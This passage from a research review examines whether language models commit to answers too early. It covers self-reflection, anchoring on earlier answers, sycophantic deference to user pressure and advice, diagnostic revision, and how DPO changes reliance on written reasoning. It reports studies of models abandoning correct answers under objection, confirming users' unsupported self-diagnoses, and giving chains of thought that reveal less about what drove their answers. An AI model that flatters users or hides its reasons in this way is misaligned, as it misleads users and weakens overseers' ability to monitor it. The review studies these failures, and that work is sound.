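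A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that a model corrects. Reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. If a model's first answer is right 75% of the time, reflection would cut its mistakes by 6% to 14%, after subtracting the right answers it makes wrong. Most mistakes would remain, even though reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens.

The method also misses any revision before the first candidate answer. A model that tries a bad approach and abandons it without writing down a result has revised its reasoning, but Kang and colleagues would count no reflection. This may partly explain why they found fewer reflections on hard problems than on easy ones, since the first candidate answer to a hard problem came later.

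Medical models show a similar pattern. In *MamaReason* (2026), once a model had selected the same diagnosis twice in its reasoning, that diagnosis matched its final one in 67 of 72 cases for the version trained with supervised fine-tuning and 84 of 91 for the version trained with reinforcement learning. A few of the later changes improved the diagnosis, and stopping at the second selection would have prevented them.

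### Whether more reflection would have helped

A model that checks its answer and still leaves a mistake in it may be unable to correct that mistake. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* by making two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, reflect in a different way.

On their own, the models gained almost nothing from checking an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none and replaced three right answers with wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning, with little analysis of why an attempt had failed.

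Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut off each reasoning chain just after that answer. Using instructions and examples, they prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider what would have happened had it reasoned differently, and adjust its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases.

This comes close to showing premature commitment, because the models could have solved most of these problems by reasoning further. But asking for the cause of an error reveals that there is one. The model might also have corrected some of the 62 answers by trying again from the same point without the new instructions.

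The experiment also doesn't show how many right answers the same instructions would turn into wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 got 87% of the AIME problems in the study right. In 100 such problems, correcting 69% of the 13 mistakes would add nine right answers, but the instructions would cancel that gain if they also made about one in ten of the 87 right answers wrong.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, included right answers as well as wrong ones. They collected more than a million chains from small models during reinforcement learning on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o looked for places where a model gave up one strategy and took up another. It found them in only 6.3% of chains, and those chains were usually less accurate than the rest.

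Reconsidering worked better when the researchers chose the timing. They asked models to think again when the probabilities for the next word were spread widely, a sign of uncertainty, and this raised accuracy by 8.4 points on one set of maths problems. When models changed strategy on their own, it did not reliably help, even when they were uncertain. The models apparently had some ability to improve their answers but didn't use it at the right time.

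In other cases, a model repeats a mistake because it lacks the skill to avoid it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models write original trick questions that met a set of rules. When a question failed, the model explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed second attempts broke the same rule as the first. The task required the models to replace the failed question, so commitment to an earlier answer is a poor explanation for these failures.

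The same caution applies when a model gives the same wrong answer with and without reasoning. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer questions directly and then with full reasoning. Among the questions it got wrong when answering directly, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 26% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, and 62% of the time on MuSR, the set of multi-step stories. The model may repeat an answer because it still misunderstands the question in the same way. MuSR questions also have fewer options than MMLU-Pro questions, which have up to ten, so two wrong answers are more likely to match by chance.

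Shen and Yao also looked at chains in which the model was confident of one answer partway through but finished with another. They showed Qwen3-8B both answers without saying which was which, and it chose the later one more than 95% of the time. When exactly one of the two was right, their figures imply that the later answer was right in about 63% of cases on MMLU-Pro but only 47% on MuSR. On MuSR's stories, then, dropping a confident answer lost slightly more correct answers than it gained, so more revision would not necessarily improve accuracy.

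### Seeing its own earlier answer

In all these chains of thought, the model could see what it had already written. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by hiding a model's first answer from it (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*).

Their main experiment gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitude of towns, each with two options. The model answered directly, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each option. They then asked the question again, with advice that supposedly came from another language model. They varied three things:

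- The prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx".
- The advice contradicted the first answer, agreed with it or was blank.
- The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as a figure between 50% (no better than guessing) and 100%.

The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could combine these conditions freely. The table shows how often the model's second answer differed from its first.

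| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with the first answer | close to 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% follows from the average and the other two figures.)

Blank advice gives the model no new information, so that row isolates the effect of seeing the first answer. When the answer was hidden, the model in effect started over, and random variation sometimes led it to the other option. It never switched when the answer was visible, which isn't a fault in itself, since it had no reason to.

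The problem is the model's confidence in its first answer. That confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, but too high by 21 percentage points on average when the answer was visible. The model had treated its own earlier answer as evidence that the answer was correct.

One of three explanations Kumaran and colleagues tested was that the model was simply copying its earlier answer. They gave it an easier task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes presented a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its real answers 8.8% of the time, so it must have been processing the question again.

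Text in the prompt might also outweigh knowledge stored in the model's weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2% of the time) than when it could not (33.2%).

Finally, seeing the first answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when the answer was its own. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time if it was visible and 31.3% if it was hidden, which is no real difference. The prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made its answer easier to discard, but it is still striking that the effect disappeared completely.

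### Giving too much weight to contradiction

The same experiment found the opposite problem when advice contradicted the model. If a model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the other option, the model's confidence should become:

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a)

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall 17 points to 63% (0.24 / 0.38), and it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have, on average. In this example, that would leave the model at 37%, so it would switch. Advice that agreed with the first answer changed Gemma's confidence by 1.1 times the correct amount.

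The formula also implies that a model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence. An adviser who is right 60% of the time should therefore overturn only answers held with less than 60% confidence. But Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 92%. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 77%.

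When the first answer was visible, these two faults partly cancelled out. After contradictory advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low if the answer was hidden and 9 points too high if it was visible. Its resistance to advice when the answer was visible was therefore closer to the right response than its tendency to switch when the answer was hidden, even though the resistance looks stubborn.

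Three other models behaved in broadly similar ways:

| Model | Reduction in changed answers when the first was visible (points) | Changed after contradiction, hidden | Changed after contradiction, visible | Fall in confidence compared with the correct fall, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
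| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured |

GPT-4o is the clearest example of how a model can stick to its answer when unchallenged but readily change it when challenged. When the advice was blank, GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time if its first answer was hidden, but only 0.7% of the time if that answer was shown. When the advice contradicted the first answer, showing that answer made very little difference to how often GPT-4o changed it.

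Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may cause the oversensitivity to contradiction by teaching models to defer to others. If so, preference training would make models *less* committed to their answers in this situation, the opposite of what we would expect if it made them commit too early. They did not test this explanation, but they propose repeating the experiment on models without RLHF.

The experiment also has limited bearing on reasoning. Gemma gave its first answer in a fixed format without any working, so the results may not apply to an answer that a model has reached partway through a chain of thought but not yet announced.

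### Facts that arrive one at a time

New facts about a problem give a model a better reason to change its answer than advice does, because advice is only someone else's opinion. A model that answers before it has all the facts will often need to change its answer.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. If the user mentions last that two melt every 15 minutes, a model that has already answered "three hours" must change its answer to five.

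Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Splitting the instruction had not removed much information, since models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance. Receiving the pieces gradually also gave models extra chances to answer, because the conversation ended as soon as they got the answer right. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

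Laban and Hayashi also tried adding a final message that repeated every piece. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the instruction arrived | Score |
|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, then all of them repeated | 76.6 |

After the final message, GPT-4o had all the information from the single-message version but scored 14 points lower, so something in the earlier conversation was still hurting its performance. Laban and Hayashi think that models relied too heavily on their own earlier answers, but they also found that models neglected the middle of the conversation and wrote long replies full of assumptions. Deleting the model's earlier answers, as Kumaran and colleagues did, and repeating the test would help show how much those answers lower the score.

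Getting information gradually through conversation doesn't always cause such a large loss. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models diagnosed cases from a medical exam. Their accuracy differed by at most 6 points between reading the whole case at once and holding an ordinary consultation. It fell much further when the simulated patients had cognitive biases that affected what they told the model.

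A user's certainty can also change a model's response, even when the user adds no evidence. *When conviction outpaces evidence* describes five-message conversations with users who thought they had ADHD. The share of replies that confirmed the diagnosis without support rose from 4.9% to 33.3% when users only became more convinced, but from 4.2% to 7.6% when they added clinical evidence. As in the advice experiment, the models gave way too readily to disagreement or insistence.

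### Later findings in diagnosis

Diagnosis is a natural test of revision because doctors usually learn about a patient in stages. *CLIMB* (2026) used consultations in which the patient had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 was about twice as likely to identify the condition whose findings came first, although it was instructed not to stop at one diagnosis. This resembles the primacy effect in people. But the first diagnosis was correct, so the model's mistake was to stop looking, and it had no wrong answer to revise.

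Models that stop too soon can miss answers they would have reached with more evidence. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models received evidence bit by bit and chose when to submit a diagnosis. For cases in which a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early, the researchers showed it the evidence up to the point where there was enough to identify the right one. The model then ranked the right diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model tested.

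This is premature closure in the medical sense, but the models read the fuller evidence in a new conversation that didn't include their earlier diagnosis. The result shows what they lost by stopping, but not whether they would have revised their first diagnosis if they could still see it. Telling models to hold back when unsure only partly reduces this kind of error. When Handler and colleagues did so, the average rate at which models chose an answer to exam questions with no correct option fell from about 70% to 48%.

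Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, did keep the first diagnosis in view. They gave four models a patient's history, asked for three possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and then supplied the examination and test results. Half of the 56 patients had a common lung disease, which the models usually recognised at once. The other half had relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease that inflames cartilage:

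| Model | Right diagnosis ranked first after the history | Right diagnosis among the first three | Right final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 10 of 28 | 12 of 28 | 22 of 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 of 28 | 12 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 2 of 28 | 4 of 28 | 8 of 28 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 3 of 28 | 5 of 28 | 7 of 28 |

In total, the models ranked the rare disease first 24 times but ended with it 57 times, so they did revise their answers. The disease was among their first three possibilities only 33 times, so in at least 24 cases a model ended with a correct diagnosis that wasn't on its original list, despite instructions to base the final diagnosis on that list.

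The models still got the rare disease wrong in 55 of 112 attempts. The most common error was ignoring negative evidence, such as a test result that counted against the chosen diagnosis. It accounted for 21 of the 61 errors the researchers identified (some cases had more than one). Like the analysis of doctors' errors, this count covers only cases that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often models overlook negative evidence in general.

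*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gives examples of premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too early. One model noticed that a patient's skin lesion was the wrong colour for Kaposi sarcoma, a type of cancer, and listed lymphoma as an alternative, but still chose Kaposi sarcoma. In another case, a model repeated its diagnosis from the previous round without using any new data. These are individual examples, so they can't show how common premature closure is.

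### When models change their beliefs too readily

A more general test is whether a model's changes of belief are predictable. *Martingale Score* (2025) defines *belief entrenchment* as a systematic tendency to become more confident in what one already believes, regardless of the evidence. Someone who weighs evidence properly has no such tendency, because their expected gains and losses of confidence balance out.

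The earlier example of a model with 80% confidence and a 70% accurate adviser shows why. By the model's own estimate, the adviser will agree with it 62% of the time, which should raise its confidence to 90%. The other 38% of the time, the adviser will disagree, and confidence should fall to 63%. The weighted average of these two confidence levels is 80%, where the model started. If models with 80% confidence instead tend to finish at 90%, they are entrenched. If they tend to finish well below 80%, they are overreacting to new information or began with too much confidence.

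*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this test to reasoning models that chose a series of biochemical experiments and saw the results. Another model estimated from their reasoning how strongly they believed in each option. The results ruled out entrenchment. The models seemed to replace most of their initial belief after the first step, and their later changes were closer to what the evidence justified.

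These beliefs are estimated from written reasoning and can differ from a model's internal probabilities. Experimental results are also hard to ignore because they directly measure what the model is trying to find out. A subtle clue against a diagnosis may be much easier to miss. Still, the result makes it unlikely that current reasoning models generally fail to revise their answers.

### The missing comparison

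Most of these studies tested only finished models, so they can't show whether preference training made revision more or less likely. *MamaReason* compares SFT with reinforcement learning, but that comparison does not isolate preference training. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro followed models through training and found that they did not come to change strategy more often, but the models were trained to solve puzzles and maths problems, not to satisfy raters.

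Researchers could make the missing comparison by running Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on one model's SFT checkpoint and again after preference training. With blank advice, the confidence the model gains from seeing its own answer would measure its attachment to that answer. With contradictory advice and the first answer hidden, the fall in confidence would measure its deference to others. Preference training could increase both, and a simple count of changed answers might stay the same because the two effects offset each other.

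## The same model before and after preference training

Some developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers can test the same model before and after preference training. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on the claim, but the ones described here measured things that early commitment should affect, such as how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, rather than when the model commits.

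### Corrupting the reasoning or the question

If a model settles on its answer before it reasons, damaging the reasoning shouldn't change the answer much. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* by changing one part of the text at a time. In one test they kept the question and corrupted the chain of thought by replacing its numbers with random digits or, in logic problems, negating the last third of its statements. In another they kept the chain of thought and biased the question by adding that the user thought some wrong answer was correct.

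Suppose a model has worked out that the coat costs £96. If it relies on its reasoning, changing "20% of £80 is £16" to "20% of £80 is £71" should change its answer, and adding "I think the answer is £100" to the question should not. If the answer stays at £96 after the first change but switches to £100 after the second, the reasoning had little effect on the answer.

GPT-3.5 relied on its written reasoning in one task and was swayed by a wrong suggestion in another. On school maths problems, corrupting the reasoning cut its accuracy from 74% to 2%, while a wrong suggestion made no difference. On long additions, corrupting the reasoning lowered its accuracy by only 2 points, but a wrong suggestion cut it from 78% to 23%.

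Bao and colleagues then compared three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after SFT followed by DPO. They also measured the effect of rewording the question and of supplying a fully correct chain of thought. The table shows the average change in accuracy over six tasks, in percentage points.

| Version | Effect of changing the reasoning | Effect of changing the question | Accuracy |
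|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.4 | 11.1 | 31.3% |
| SFT | 17.9 | 15.6 | 30.0% |
| DPO | 13.8 | 6.6 | 27.5% |

The reasoning mattered less after each stage, but a model that gets few answers right has little accuracy to lose. The DPO version got only 1% of the multiplications right, so corrupting its reasoning could lower its accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. The base model got 17.6% right, and corrupting its reasoning lowered that to zero.

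Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, dealt with this by dividing each loss by the largest loss possible:

relative effect = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

They kept only the two harmful changes, corrupted reasoning and wrong suggestions. By this measure, DPO cut the direct influence of the question on the answer from 36.9% in the base model to 19.7%, and the influence of the reasoning from 39.9% to 30.1%. The base and DPO figures are rescaled from those of Bao and colleagues, not measured in a new experiment.

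The rescaling also creates a new problem. The base model got one of 500 additions right, and lost it when the question contained a wrong suggestion, which counts as a 100% effect. The DPO version got none right and had nothing to lose, which counts as 0%. That single sum accounts for 16.7 of the 17.2 points by which the question's influence fell. Leaving out addition gives a different picture:

| Version | Influence of question, all six tasks | Without addition | Influence of reasoning, all six tasks | Without addition |
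|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.9% | 24.3% | 39.9% | 47.8% |
| SFT | 39.4% | 27.3% | 32.4% | 38.9% |
| DPO | 19.7% | 23.7% | 30.1% | 36.1% |

The fall in the question's influence nearly disappears. The fall in the reasoning's influence remains, but part of it comes from multiplication, where the DPO version had five right answers and lost three of them. When both arithmetic tasks are excluded, the reasoning's influence is about 35% in the base model, 26% after SFT and 30% after DPO, so DPO appears to have restored some of the influence that SFT removed.

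Even at face value, the results are mixed evidence for early commitment. If a model commits before reasoning, its answer should depend less on its reasoning and more on the question. After DPO, the answer did depend less on the reasoning, but its dependence on the question also fell or stayed about the same. Resisting corrupted reasoning can also be a good sign, if the model has detected the error. A model that detects that 20% of £80 can't be £71, and still answers £96, gets the same result in this test as one that settled on £96 before it started. A wrong suggestion from a user tests deference as well as commitment.

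Bao and colleagues' results are more informative for the chains of thought they corrected than for those they corrupted. Given correct reasoning for school maths problems, the base model answered 100% correctly, the SFT version 99.4% and the DPO version 84.6%. On a set of logic problems, the figures were 85.5%, 75.5% and 54.8%. The DPO version was evidently worse at using good reasoning, as we would expect if it had already leaned towards an answer. But it may simply have handled the prompts badly, since they used four worked examples to suit the base model.

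When the reasoning on school maths problems was corrupted, the base model lost 98% of its right answers, the SFT version 97% and the DPO version 96%. If DPO had made the model settle on its answers before reasoning, many more of them should have stayed right. The test is weaker evidence about answers the model settles on partway through, because the corruption could also have changed the last figure in the working, which the model may have copied.

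### Relying on earlier steps

A newer comparison suggests the opposite. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave addition problems to three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, in the version without a long chain of thought. The intermediate steps of addition are known. Adding 47 and 38, for example, requires carrying a 1 from 7 + 8 = 15 into the tens column. Dalton could therefore check how much later text depended on the statement about the carry.

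The method was to stop the model from attending to one statement in its working, leave the rest of the text in place, and see how far its predictions shifted. The size of the shift is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without access to the statement, averaged over tokens. Each statement's score is:

importance = max(largest shift in any later step, shift in the final answer)

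Statements that used a carry scored higher after DPO than after SFT, and they also scored higher in the final model, which had gone through RLVR too. If DPO had made the model settle on a sum before working it out, these statements should have mattered less. But a high score doesn't prove that the answer depended on the carry, because blocking a statement may change only the next line of working. The pattern was also weaker for subtraction.

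Dalton also gave each checkpoint the others' reasoning and asked for an answer. All three did about equally well with the same reasoning, and all three did best with the final model's. DPO therefore didn't make Olmo 3 noticeably worse at using written reasoning, although it did make Mistral worse. Only the final model did significantly better when it reasoned than when it answered directly (by 6.2 points), and this gain was not significantly larger than the SFT version's. So DPO made the model more sensitive to its own reasoning without making that reasoning much better.

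These accuracy figures cover only problems on which a checkpoint finished both its direct answer and its reasoned one within 2,048 tokens. Out of 384 problems, that left 383 for the SFT version, 312 for the DPO version and 291 for the final model. The later checkpoints were evidently more likely to keep writing, and we would not expect this if preference training made models stop early. But some of the extra text was useless, since Dalton notes that on six-digit problems the final model often failed to make progress and never stopped.

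### Explanations that predict behaviour

If preference training leads to post-hoc rationalization, a model's explanations may tell us little about how it will answer similar questions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this with a prediction test. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts what the first would say about a similar patient, for instance one who is older, both with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

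score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the second model less accurate.

In Olmo 3, explanations became more informative through post-training at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, with and without a long chain of thought. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version reached 34.3% after extended RLVR. The only decline was in the version without a long chain of thought, where a second round of SFT made explanations less informative.

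This is evidence against the idea that post-training makes models give empty justifications, but it is weaker evidence about when they settle on an answer. A model could settle on an answer instantly by applying a consistent rule, such as "chest pain and over 60 means heart disease", and then report the rule accurately. Mayne and colleagues also varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first, so some explanations came after the answer.

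In their results for 18 models from other families, explanations helped prediction most when the model's stated confidence was high (11.9 points) and least when it was low (4.5 points). But high-confidence answers were right only 57% of the time, against 68% for the rare low-confidence ones. High stated confidence may therefore be a sign that the model has a clear rule, but not that the rule is a good one. The pattern was consistent in the commercial models but not in the small open ones, so it may not hold for Olmo 3.

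Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) also compared Olmo 3 checkpoints, with less encouraging results. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, they found that after DPO, the model's reasoning revealed somewhat less about what had influenced its answers.

### Agreement with users

The clearest changes after DPO are in how models respond to users. Blank and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave up right answers under pressure more than twice as often after DPO as after SFT, and that RLVR left the rate about the same. These rates are averages over 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to the claim that a textbook disagreed.

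The model was instructed to reply with only a short answer, so the experiment measures how firmly a model holds an answer it has already given. It can't show whether the model would revise an answer while reasoning.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, studied agreement on questions with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. The user says either "Luna is the better choice, right?" or "Luna is the better choice, maybe?", and the model has to reply yes or no. Parikh defines the *confidence gap* as:

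confidence gap = share of yes answers to "maybe?" − share of yes answers to "right?"

A positive gap means that the model agrees more with users who sound unsure than with users who sound confident. The gap was positive for 103 of 106 models, and the average was 27 points.

Parikh also tested checkpoints from four open training pipelines: two for Olmo models, one for Tulu 3 (an earlier model from the Allen Institute), and one for Nemotron. Only the base and final versions of Nemotron were available. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

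| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −3 | 7 | 18 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Tulu 3 8B | −4 | 13 | 30 | 22 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0 | – | – | 28 |

Every final model had a clear gap, but no base model did. SFT had already produced a gap in the three pipelines with intermediate checkpoints, so DPO isn't the only cause. DPO then widened the gap in two of them, though the increase is clear only in Tulu 3, where the 95% intervals don't overlap (7 to 19 points after SFT, 22 to 38 after DPO). In the smaller Olmo model, DPO made no detectable difference.

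The same models don't resist confident users in general, so resistance to pushiness doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked if it was the better choice, the larger Olmo model agreed more often than it did with a neutral question, by 19 points after SFT and 42 points after DPO. Part of the gap may come from the meaning of "maybe", since a model can reasonably accept that Luna is *maybe* the better name and then accept the same about Willow.

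The two kinds of agreement don't rise and fall together. DPO widened the confidence gap more in Tulu 3 than in any other pipeline, yet Blank and colleagues found that Tulu 3 gave in to objections slightly less often after DPO. A change in one measure of agreement is therefore a poor guide to changes in another, and a worse guide to how a model treats its own unfinished reasoning.

### What Olmo 3's preference pairs passed on

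Olmo 3's preference pairs came largely from other models, whereas the claim about preference training is based on the idea that raters like confident answers. The version that Blank and colleagues studied used pairs from two Qwen models, pairs chosen by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations.

Training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone produced less than half of the increase in switching under pressure. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a slightly larger increase than the full dataset, and the model switched 35% of the time.

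If anything, the preference labels discouraged false agreement. Only 5.9% of the chosen responses agreed with a view the user had expressed, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair accepted a false premise, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues explain the result from the reward that DPO infers from the pairs. If one model, C, wrote every chosen response and another, R, wrote every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is:

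ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

Here p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that C and R would write y. The formula rewards anything that C does more often than R, whether or not it makes the response better. If C used some phrase in 30% of its answers and R used it in 10%, using that phrase would add about ln 3 ≈ 1.1 to the reward.

By the same reasoning, if C gives in to objections at a rate s_C and R at a rate s_R, the trained model should give in more often when ln(s_C/s_R) is higher. The larger Qwen model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one, so ln(s_C/s_R) is 3.1 for Olmo 3's pairs and −3.1 when the labels are swapped. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on pairs from different teachers, and ln(s_C/s_R) explained 76% of the variation in how often those models gave in.

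The contrast between the two teachers seems essential. Plain SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that train on both chosen and rejected responses matched or exceeded it. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tulu 3's preference data with Qwen pairs, the rate at which the model gave in rose to more than double its SFT level, whereas it had fallen slightly with the original data.

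A habit of committing early could spread in the same way. If the larger Qwen model settles on its answers earlier than the small one, DPO on their responses should push Olmo 3 towards early commitment, even if no person or judge ever favoured confidence. If the larger model settles later, DPO should make Olmo 3 commit later too. The effect of preference training on commitment would then depend on the pairs used.

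Researchers could test this with the same design by measuring how early each teacher model commits, training students on pairs from teachers that differ in this, and checking whether the difference predicts when the students commit. The test wouldn't isolate confidence, since a larger teacher also knows more and writes better answers. But it would show whether DPO can pass on commitment, so researchers wouldn't have to infer that from a study of sycophancy.

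### Other differences between checkpoints

Blank and colleagues deliberately changed the training data in only some of their experiments. The other comparisons use the published checkpoints as they are, and much changes from one checkpoint to the next. Dalton acknowledges that comparing successive checkpoints can't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of the data and the developers' other choices.

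Mayne and colleagues mention that Olmo 3's DPO stage included measures to shorten outputs, which could make the model commit earlier even if the training didn't favor confident answers.

The order of the stages is another difficulty. DPO always comes after SFT in these pipelines, so its measured effect depends on what SFT has already changed. In Olmo 3, for example, SFT had removed most of the variety in the answers before DPO began. DPO can also change the effect of later training. Ettinger and colleagues found that RLVR improved Olmo 3 more when it followed DPO than when it came straight after SFT. Without versions that skip or reorder stages, we can't assign each stage a share of the final behaviour.

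Accuracy might seem a simple way to tell whether DPO did harm, but it changed in different directions. Mistral got worse. In Olmo 3's reasoning versions, DPO mostly helped on hard problems:

| Problem set | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO | 32B, final | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 7B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 57.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| OMEGA (maths) | 43.1% | 45.2% | 50.6% | 37.8% | 40.5% | 45.0% |
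| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 57.9% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| MATH (easier maths) | 95.6% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 95.1% |

The exception is the smaller model on MATH, which lost 2 points after DPO, well above the usual variation between runs of about a quarter of a point. Both models improved on the harder sets, where cutting deliberation short should lower scores the most.

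So if DPO did make Olmo 3 commit too early, its other effects raised accuracy by more than early commitment lowered it. This is possible, because a model can get better at choosing a method and still give up its alternatives too soon. The accuracy figures would show only the net result.

The range of models is narrow too. Blank and colleagues point out that few developers release both their checkpoints and their data, and most of these results come from Olmo and Tulu, which share a developer. None of the checkpoints with a separate DPO stage has more than 32 billion parameters. Companies that train the largest models may use quite different preference data, including far more of the human ratings that the claim is about.

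A first measurement of commitment wouldn't require new training. Olmo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints are public, so anyone with enough computing power could run forced early answering on both, using the same hard problems, and see whether they settle on their answers at different points.

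## Other causes of early commitment

Even without preference training, a model could commit early because of its size, its pretraining, rewards for correct answers, the examples it was trained to imitate, or pressure to keep its reasoning short.

### Scale and pretraining

If a model already commits early before preference training, something else must be responsible. Gai and colleagues report such a case in their comparison of three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which they tested on chemistry questions before doing any reinforcement learning. They forced answers at six points in each chain of thought and combined the results into a score:

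score = 0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀

Here c₂₀ is the share of answers forced 20% of the way through the reasoning that match the final answer. The score is −0.7 if agreement rises evenly from 0 to 1, and 0 if agreement never changes. At every threshold tested, the share of chains scoring above it rose with model size.

Larger models would be expected to commit earlier because they know more and can work out more before they write anything, so they need the written reasoning less often. If so, much of their early commitment isn't premature. The trend also held among correct answers, but that doesn't show that the early commitment was premature, because most questions that a model can answer from memory end up in that group.

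It is also unclear whether all three were base models. Gai and colleagues call them that, but their training details list "Qwen3-1.7B", "Qwen3-4B-Base" and "Qwen3-8B". *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes, lists "Qwen3-8B" as the post-trained version and a separate base model with "Base" in its name. If the comparison used the versions in the training details, only the 4B model was a base model.

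Model size seems to matter much less than the task. After reinforcement learning on science questions, the three models scored −0.033, −0.012 and 0.031, in order of size. Three models of similar sizes trained on hard maths problems scored between −0.52 and −0.46.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give better evidence that pretraining shapes this kind of behaviour. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example answers, repeated this with three random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring. In one anchoring test, the model chooses what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first being asked whether it should be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

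Itzhak and colleagues tested whether the biases came from pretraining or from the examples by checking whether models resembled each other more when they shared a base model or when they were trained on the same examples. They compared the two groupings with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by examples scored 0.028, so pretraining mattered more, although the groups overlapped heavily in both cases. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

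These experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether preference training would change the biases more. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so grouping by base model can't isolate the effect of pretraining data. And a number in the question can anchor a model without making it settle on its answer early. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a finished model's behavior comes from the last stage of training.

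### Rewards for correct answers

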